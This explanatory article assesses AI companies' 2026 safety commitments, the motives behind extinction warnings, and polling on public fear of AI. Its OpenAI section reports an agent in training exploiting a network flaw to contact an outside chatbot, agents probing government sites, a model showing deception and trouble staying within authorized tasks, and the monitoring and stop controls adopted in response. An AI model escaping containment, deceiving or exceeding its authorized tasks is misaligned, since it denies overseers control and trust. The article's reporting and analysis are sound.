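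Amodei's wording is narrower than some headlines. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post by StanislavKrym (2026) on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage in full. Amodei describes a late start rather than a halt to training that was under way. The delay did not affect models that Anthropic had already finished, so it could still release two in November.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The arithmetic supports him if the delay sets the company back by the full six weeks. A three-month lead is about 13 weeks, so the delay would use up

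6 ÷ 13 = 46 percent

of it, or just under half. It would use up 23 percent of a six-month lead, and more than all of a one-month lead.

The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI may be far smaller. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which models AI development and favors a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated that the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks his model slightly underestimates this effect. Such models rest on many guesses. Still, a company can start one training run six weeks late and lose much less than six weeks of progress.

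Even a complete stop of six weeks would leave Anthropic moving quickly by its own past standards. If it made progress at twice its old rate for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still advance at

2 × 46 ÷ 52 = 1.77

times the old rate. And six weeks is about a ninth of one year, the lower end of the time that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk. He could fairly reply that he was describing what a coordinated slowdown would achieve, and that one company can't buy the world a year by itself.

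Investors did not treat the announcement as a sacrifice. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading, at $98.85, after falling below their listing price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, because prices move for many reasons.

### Would the delay have happened anyway?

A delay is a credible signal only if Anthropic would otherwise have started sooner. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would now spend the time and computing power on the later stages of training, as part of its normal cycle. If so, Anthropic gave up nothing by announcing the delay.

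Nobody outside Anthropic can yet rule this out, because outsiders don't know when the company had planned to start the run and can't see what its computers have been doing since. Anthropic's release of new models in November doesn't settle the question, because it is consistent with both a real delay and an ordinary lull.

Other commenters defended Amodei. One thought a fake pause would lose trust for very little gain, and another expected someone inside to expose it. These are reasons to think the delay is probably real, but silence from employees is weak evidence after only a few days, and the people who know the training schedule may be bound to keep it secret.

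Three kinds of record would settle the matter: a dated plan, written before the decision, that shows an earlier start date; logs of how Anthropic used its computing power from November to January; and minutes of the decision itself. Anthropic is unlikely to publish any of them, but it could show them to METR. A one-line confirmation from METR that the company had moved the start date would be stronger evidence than another essay. Amodei described the evaluators as the key to verifying any pacing commitment, and checking these records would be an obvious first task for them.

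Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had "recently" decided on the delay. If the company decided before the share sale, a reporter can check whether the final prospectus mentioned the delay and, if it didn't, ask why investors learned of it afterward.

### The fourteen-day wait

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement. He wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he recommends for everyone.

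Lifland found this wait more useful than the six-week delay because it applies again to each new model. He estimated that a 14-day wait, if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, he estimated delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. He assumed that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement in a model, an assumption he called generous.

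The promise has two weaknesses: Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and it can end an experiment whenever it likes. The wait may also slow the company very little if it would have spent two weeks testing a new model anyway. To check whether Anthropic kept the promise, an evaluator would need to know when training ended and when staff first used the model for capabilities research. This can't be checked until Anthropic finishes another frontier model.

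### The appeals become more specific

In the second essay, Amodei turned his appeal for coordination into an outline for a law. Besides the waiting period, it would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block a company from training a dangerous model, using it internally or releasing it. He wrote that "any federal bill should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

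This is much stronger than Anthropic's leaked draft bill, especially on evaluators and state laws. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with Amodei about state laws and lawsuits, but considered even the best current safety practice "woefully inadequate". Lifland supported the sections on risk assessment, testing and evaluators, but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require a deal with China.

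Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This resembles a pledge to pause, but it depends on Anthropic's own belief, and outsiders could never show that Anthropic had come to hold it.

An outline in an essay is not binding, so the fair test of the appeals is whether Anthropic's lobbyists now give legislators a text that matches the outline.

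### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has stopped more work than Anthropic, though each time after something had gone wrong. On August 18, after the attack on Hugging Face, it disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

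Reports differed over how much training OpenAI had stopped. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described a pause in frontier training efforts, while ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) was more exact, limiting the pause to "some" training in its headline. Both reports and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) relied on what OpenAI had announced, so the three count as one source.

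The second pause shows why dates matter. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI made the decision hours after disclosing, on September 25, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. KQED ran a similar headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Readers would naturally conclude that the agents' behavior on those websites caused the pause.

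OpenAI later gave a different date and reason for the pause. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), it ran from September 20 to October 1. On the first day, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models while it investigated, and added two independent barriers.

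The two stops add up to about three and a half weeks, not counting the hold on the largest run, though they covered different work. They fit OpenAI's promise to stop when it cannot safeguard a system. They are weaker evidence that it is willing to slow down for the sake of safety, because a company whose models keep escaping has practical and legal reasons to stop and fix the problem.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, was more voluntary, since no outsider had forced it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had shown more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Anyone can confirm that the model was not released, but only OpenAI has the test results. The model's successor came out in November, so the decision seems to have cost the company only weeks of sales.

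### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, monitors all their activity and has its strongest models try to break out. As 日本時事新聞 explained, the company does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage.

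The most specific rule is that a central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much shorter than September's two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, and much of September's delay may have come before that. To reduce that earlier delay, a separate rule stops a job automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

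All of this comes from OpenAI. An outside evaluator could test the 35-second limit in an afternoon by ordering a stop without warning and timing it. The November rules provide for outside testing of the most capable models before release, but that is different from the lasting access OpenAI promised in September. A reporter should ask which evaluators have that access, when it began and what they may publish.

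OpenAI has been more cautious about its proposal that developers document their safety before continuing frontier training. In September, it called full safety cases (structured arguments backed by evidence) "an aspirational north star". An analyst should therefore record safety cases as a goal, and not count a training run without one as a broken promise.

### The verdicts

| Commitment | Status of the evidence | Verdict in early December 2026 |
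|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators | Confirmed by outsiders | Begun; too early to say whether access is lasting or covers everything promised |
| Anthropic will delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | Stated only by the company | Announced; no outside evidence that the run would otherwise have started sooner |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days before using new frontier models in capabilities research | Not yet testable | Open until it trains another such model |
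| Anthropic would stop if it believed AI could not be built safely | Not yet testable | No trigger that an outsider could observe |
| OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot safeguard | Stated only by the company, except that GPT-6.1 Astra's absence is public | Consistent with its conduct so far; OpenAI judges when the promise applies |
| OpenAI will admit embedded evaluators | Not yet testable | Open until OpenAI names them and their terms |
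| OpenAI will train frontier models offline and stop their output within 35 seconds of an order | Stated only by the company | Specific enough for an outsider to test |
| xAI and Google DeepMind | No promise found | Nothing to score |

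## Weighing explanations of motive

The verdicts on the 2026 commitments describe what companies did, but many readers also want to know why the companies warn of extinction at all. A company can believe its warning and still fail to act on it, as OpenAI may have done before the attack on Hugging Face. It can also do what the warning requires for an unrelated reason, such as fear of a lawsuit. A reporter therefore cannot prove that a warning was a lie just by showing that the company broke a promise.

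### Four explanations

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the most careful case that the warnings are advertising. Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, points out that AI is extremely expensive, has an unproven business model and needs customers to adopt it throughout their lives. Such a company must persuade people that its technology is immensely powerful, and warning that it could end civilization makes it sound as powerful as possible. He accepts that the danger may be real, but writes that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising" and that it helps sell the technology, "intentional or not".

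Other critics are less generous. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues that stories of rogue agents bring press coverage and impress investors, and that the environmental damage the companies do is the greater threat. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode calls coverage of Anthropic's warnings free marketing for a company that wants people to think its software is far more capable than it is.

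Lennard (2026) states the distraction explanation most clearly, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She finds the timing suspicious, because the September warnings arrived as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the AI industry with the cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. In his view, AI companies pursue the same purpose in a different way, by flooding the debate with possible future risks.

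Mistral and other European firms alleged regulatory capture, which would work if governments decided that AI is too dangerous for most companies and left it to a few large ones with good political connections. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* was similarly suspicious of Jacob Coxon and described his message as a pitch for regulation. But capture poorly explains Coxon's own conduct, since he had left Anthropic, the company that would benefit.

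Alexander defends the fourth explanation, sincere belief, and calls the other three "clearly false". He argues that company leaders held these views before they had companies, that experts with no stake in the companies share them, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". He is not neutral, because he helped write *AI 2027*, a forecast of dangerous AI progress, with Daniel Kokotajlo.

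The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Serazio describes what a warning does for a company, whatever the speaker intends. Lennard likewise sets aside what executives "actually believe" and calls talk of extinction "highly convenient". Proof that Amodei is sincere would refute neither argument, only the stronger claim that executives invented the danger or repeat warnings they don't believe. Karpf, for example, holds both that Amodei is sincere and that the rules Amodei asks for favor Anthropic.

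### Views from before the companies existed

Alexander's best evidence about an individual concerns Amodei. A 62-page record dated October 27, 2013 shows him debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about superintelligence, on how to deal with its risk. OpenAI did not exist yet, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race in which developers neglect safety, and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate.

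Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser in 2017. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Hedley gave executives a presentation on averting a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body modeled on NATO. Amodei publicly proposed something similar nine years later. Hedley also recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?" This is one man's memory of a colleague, but it suggests that executives at the same company can have different motives.

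Musk's warnings go back to 2014, before he helped found OpenAI and long before xAI. Altman's are less useful as evidence because he made his remark about the end of the world in 2015, the year OpenAI began, and may already have had a company in mind.

Amodei's early record makes it very unlikely that he invented the danger to sell Claude, but it is much weaker evidence about what he believes now. People change their minds over 13 years, especially if they become rich, and someone who once believed a warning can keep repeating it because it has become useful. Altman became more reassuring as OpenAI grew. That is some evidence against the theory that fear helps sell AI, although fear may have been useful to OpenAI as a start-up and a problem once it had hundreds of millions of customers.

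### Researchers with less to gain

Alexander also names prominent scientists who share the concern. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10 and 50 percent. Yoshua Bengio turned to campaigning the same year. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, isn't worried and now runs a $3 billion AI company.

More people who have worked at AI companies have since given warnings. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50 percent.

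Most of these people once worked for the companies, and anyone can make a list of worried experts by leaving out those who aren't worried. A survey is better evidence because it also counts people who never make the news. Alexander relies on one by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, who also disputes the race defense. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of the 2024 round, whose respondents had all published at leading AI venues. According to Alexander, most were academics, over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

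It would be wrong to say that "half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone", because someone who expects humans to survive under the permanent control of machines could answer 10 percent without expecting anyone to die. The share also depends on the version of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2023 round, reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent across the different versions.

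Even the typical answer depends on which average is used. For one version of the question in 2023, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports both figures alongside the answers of an audience that had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. That audience's median before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, which shows that results can also depend heavily on who is asked.

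### Who answered the survey

The response rate is the obvious weakness. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* records 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15 percent. The organizers say their other rounds used very similar methods, but a reporter who quotes the 2024 result should look up that year's response rate in the paper.

A low response rate distorts a survey's results if worried people are more likely to reply. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano calculated that if worried researchers had been three times as likely to answer, a worried share of 40 percent among respondents would mean about 20 percent among everyone invited. He thought a bias that large was implausible. Under the same assumption, a 50 percent share among respondents would still mean 25 percent among everyone invited.

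AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think the bias was smaller. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", about 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it, and respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 percent, as everyone else. Grace runs the survey and has an interest in defending it, but a skeptic could repeat these checks on the data.

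The most useful comparison for judging motive is between researchers in industry and those in universities. If the worry were mainly a sales tactic, company researchers should report much more of it than academics do. In 2023, the median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was at least 5 percent in both groups, according to AI Impacts. Researchers also reported this worry six years before ChatGPT. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5 percent for such an outcome in a 2016 survey of researchers.

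Another survey instead asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3 percent named existential risk, according to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* That share, too, was the same in universities and companies. A larger group mentioned the control of future advanced AI. The two surveys are compatible, because a person can see a 5 or 10 percent chance of disaster and worry more about harms that seem certain, but citing only one of them will mislead readers.

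Some participants object to the survey's premise. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said such vague notions serve as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider the risk a concern. That reply is enough here, because the survey is a fairly good guide to whether informed people with nothing to sell believe AI might kill people, even though it is a poor guide to whether AI will. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

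So an executive who fears extinction holds a view that is fairly common in the field. This makes sincerity plausible, but it does not show that any particular executive is sincere.

### Where the explanations predict different things

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Executives gave the warning before it could pay, and give it in private | Amodei's record from 2013 fits; Coxon describes franker fear in private |
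| Sales pitch | Warnings are most prominent in front of investors, and other AI sellers copy them | Mostly against: Anthropic's prospectus treats extinction briefly, and the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Mistral reassure people |
| Distraction | Warnings follow bad news about present harms | The timing in September fits, but it also fits the summer's hacking incidents |
| Regulatory capture | Companies seek rules that burden rivals more than themselves | Mixed: Altman urged licensing in 2023 and opposed required government approval in 2025 |

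Coxon's testimony, if accurate, counts against the explanation that the warnings are a sales pitch. An executive who exaggerates in order to sell should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers do the reverse, softening their words for the press "to sound sensible" (quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026)). He worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could have heard them speak privately, but he named nobody, and the claim rests on his word.

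Bode's version of the sales pitch, in which companies pretend that their software is more capable than it is, makes a testable prediction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The progress they expected in six months generally took between six and 18 months. Professional forecasters, AI researchers and the public all expected less progress than there was. This is strong evidence against the idea that the companies were selling imaginary capabilities. It is not evidence against Serazio's version, because a seller can advertise a real capability.

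Share prices are less helpful for judging motive. Lennard acknowledged that AI stocks had fallen during the September warnings, which would be surprising if the warnings were meant to raise them. But Anthropic's shares rose after Amodei's essay in November.

Testing the distraction explanation requires more than a single month of dates. A reporter could list a company's extinction warnings over three years beside the lawsuits, protests and critical studies it faced, and see whether the warnings cluster after them. Researchers have run experiments on the separate question of whether the warnings actually distract the public.

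### How far one observation should move a reader

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. To use it, a reader multiplies the odds they started with by the ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The explanations must exclude each other. An executive's warning can be both something she believes and something that helps sales, so those two explanations do not. One way to separate them is by what she would do if the warning began to cost the company money. The explanation is "belief" if she would keep giving the warning and "pitch" if she would drop it.

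The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reporter learns that an executive gave the same warning at a closed staff meeting, with no customers or investors present. The reporter estimates a 60 percent chance of this happening if the executive believes the warning, and a 30 percent chance if it is a sales pitch, since a cynical executive might also want to inspire the staff. The ratio of the two chances is 60 ÷ 30, or 2.

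| Confidence in belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 33 percent |
| 50 percent | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67 percent |
| 90 percent | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 95 percent |

An observation that is twice as likely under one explanation should therefore move an undecided reader noticeably but leave a skeptic skeptical. Settling the matter takes several independent observations. Three of this strength would multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and take the undecided reader from 50 to 89 percent. Three articles about the same staff meeting report only one observation, so they would take that reader to 67 percent.

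The method also applies when the warning is missing. If the reporter gets a full record of the meeting and the warning is not in it, the chance of that was 40 percent under belief and 70 percent under pitch. The undecided reader should then lower the probability of belief from 50 to 36 percent. Someone who would have counted the warning as proof of sincerity can't ignore its absence. A critic who treats every warning as hype and every reassurance as a cover-up is no longer testing the company's motives.

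Now suppose the executive repeats the warning on television. If that was 80 percent likely whether the executive believes the warning or is using it as a pitch, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Much of the evidence in public arguments about motive is of this kind. For example, a cynic and a sincere believer in the race defense would both keep building AI, yet critics often cite the fact that the companies do. A warning shortly before a share sale looks more damning, but the two could easily coincide without either causing the other, because a sudden jump in what models can do would both frighten a sincere executive and attract investors.

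Amodei's 2013 debate is far more likely if he believes the warning today than if he never believed it, so it is strong evidence against the second explanation. But it is about equally likely if he believed the warning then and now only finds it profitable, so it doesn't help determine whether he still believes it.

### What a reporter can say about motive

Without inside information, a reporter can state what an executive said, what the company stood to gain at the time and what the same person said before there was anything to gain. For example, "Amodei, who has discussed the risk since 2013, repeated his warning two weeks after his company's shares began trading" is fair to him and to his critics. A reporter can also say that a warning helped a company, which is a claim about effect rather than motive, if there is evidence, such as customers who cite the warning as a reason for buying.

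The claim that a company warned of extinction to raise its share price, distract the public or shut out rivals is a claim about intention, and it needs documents or testimony from someone who took part in the decision. Useful documents include marketing plans, talking points, investor presentations and messages between executives from before the warning. Historians can describe the cigarette makers' motives with confidence because lawsuits forced the companies to release papers of this kind. Without similar papers from AI companies, Kayser-Bril's comparison remains an analogy. Hedley's 2017 presentation is the right sort of record for the other side, because its audience was inside the company.

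The same standard applies to praise. "Amodei genuinely fears extinction" is also a claim about his mind, and the evidence for it is mostly his own words, though it is better than the evidence that he is pretending. A document showing that one executive was cynical would be little evidence of the motives of the more than a thousand employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The reporter should therefore name the executive and not write that "the AI industry" was lying.

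## How alarming coverage affects the public

A company's warning of extinction reaches millions of people through the news, whatever the company's motive. Critics such as Lennard and Kayser-Bril think it distracts the public from present harms, and others worry that it frightens people needlessly. Researchers can test both claims with experiments and surveys.

### Five reactions that headlines confuse

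A survey question usually measures only one reaction to the risk of extinction, such as thinking it is possible, thinking it is likely, being concerned about it, losing sleep over it, or acting differently because of it. A person can have some of these reactions without the others.

| Reaction | A question that would measure it | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction possible | Could AI wipe out humanity? | Whether she expects it |
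| Thinks it likely | How probable is it in the next ten years? | Whether it bothers her |
| Is concerned | How concerned are you about it? | Whether she thinks of it between surveys |
| Feels distress | Has worry about AI kept you awake this month? | Whether news coverage caused the worry |
| Changes her behavior | Have you written to a lawmaker about AI this year? | Whether fear was the reason |

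News stories often report one public reaction as another. In a Politico poll published in September 2026, 17 percent of respondents called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity almost certain, 20 percent called it significant and 26 percent called it moderate (Anadolu Agency, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). These answers, which total 63 percent, are judgments of likelihood. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported them as fear, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported them as terror. But people can consider a risk moderate without being terrified of it, as many drivers do with the yearly risk of a car accident.

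International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) made a smaller leap of the same kind. It reported on Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 35 percent who were only "somewhat" concerned.

### Testing the distraction hypothesis

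*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of whether talk of extinction lowers concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists from the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not choose them afterward to fit the results.

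Participants were in one of four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another saw five about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in how sensational they were.

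Participants then rated AI's potential to cause catastrophes, present-day harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

The extinction headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. This effect is modest, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one step while the rest stayed the same.

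The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines should lower the ratings of present harms. They mostly did not:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Statistically significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
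| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | No, but very nearly |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, which is why the last column includes a correction. Even if headlines had no effect on anything, about three of the 69 would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), so the researchers applied a stricter test.

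Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from the one the distraction hypothesis predicts. The exception is from May, when people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less. That result narrowly missed the stricter test, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The article's title is therefore a little too firm. Hoes and Gilardi describe the data more accurately in the results section, where they write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

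Participants in every group, including those who read five headlines about the end of the world, also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe and thought AI was more capable of causing them.

### What the experiments leave out

Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions after a single set of headlines, so their results do not show whether the effect lasts until the next day or how months of such headlines would affect people. They did not test for clinical anxiety. They asked some participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible AI, which would have been evidence about behavior, but the article does not report the results.

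A control group that reads nothing is a good way to isolate the effect of a headline on its readers. But newspapers have limited space, so an extinction story may take the place of one about biased hiring software, a problem readers then might not learn about. Lawmakers also have limited time. Kayser-Bril accuses AI companies of flooding the debate with future risks, and an experiment on individual readers can't refute that claim because it concerns the whole debate. A researcher could test it by counting news stories and legislative hearings on present harms before and after a surge of extinction warnings.

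The experiments are strong evidence against the simpler claim that people who hear about extinction stop caring about everything else. Survey results are consistent with this. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of European attitudes, links fear of uncontrollable AI with more concern about misinformation and weak regulation. This is only a correlation, and some people may worry about everything. In October 2026, after a month of extinction news, about eight in ten Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

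### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people at Harvard got much more exposure to warnings about AI than five headlines provide. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

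*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment moved from the 40-to-60 percent band to the 60-to-80 percent band. Because the bands are 20 points wide, a small change in answers can move the median up a band. The average estimate rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people chose the same band both times.

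Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. Newcomers may have had the most to learn, or they may have been the easiest to sway. There is no way to tell which from the survey, because no comparison group heard an equally good speaker argue the opposite.

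The audience also doesn't resemble the public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93 percent of them agreed beforehand that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll with the same wording, 70 percent of voters agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent did. Half of the audience did not complete both surveys. Those who did may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. Soares and Kestin, the speaker and the moderator, also wrote the study, so they were measuring the effect of their own event. The result is good evidence that an hour of argument can raise some people's estimates on the same evening, but it doesn't show much more.

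### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters surveyed Americans in the weeks after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports one of these polls. The table paraphrases the questions.

| Poll | When and whom | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, by the London firm Public First | September 13–15; 2,064 adults online; margin of error 2.2 points | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
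| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20; 1,277 adults online; margin of error 3 points | Is AI having a positive or negative impact on society? | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Quinnipiac | Released September 30; adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC | Released October 8; adults nationwide | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

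CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) likewise found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Support for a halt depends heavily on the choices a pollster offers. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing for its benefits, 48 percent chose the pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, only 30 percent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems, and 47 percent preferred slowing down. A campaigner who wants a pause and a company that opposes one could therefore each accurately quote a poll that supports their case.

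Offering a middle option also makes a large difference to how people answer questions about harm. In September, 53 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In Gallup (2026), 39 percent said AI does more harm than good, but Gallup also let people answer that the harm and good are about equal, and 52 percent chose that answer.

In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26 percent called the warnings marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two results are compatible, since someone can think Amodei is honest about the danger and still not trust him to deal with it.

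### Did the coverage cause the fear?

The few questions that pollsters had asked before provide little evidence that September's news caused these numbers. Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" figure was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September. The large rise came earlier, as Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that the figure had gone up by 11 points in about a year. Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier figure for the question on human survival, so the 73 percent could be a sharp rise, a fall or no change.

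The "new high" in the Reuters headline is a rise from 36 to 39 percent in a month. If the August poll had the same margin of error as September's, 3 points, the margin on the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points,

so the rise could be chance. Reuters and Ipsos had also been asking the question only since March, which makes it a new high for about six months.

Americans expressed alarm about AI long before 2026. In May 2023, 61 percent thought it could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). That is close to Politico's 63 percent, although the questions were worded differently.

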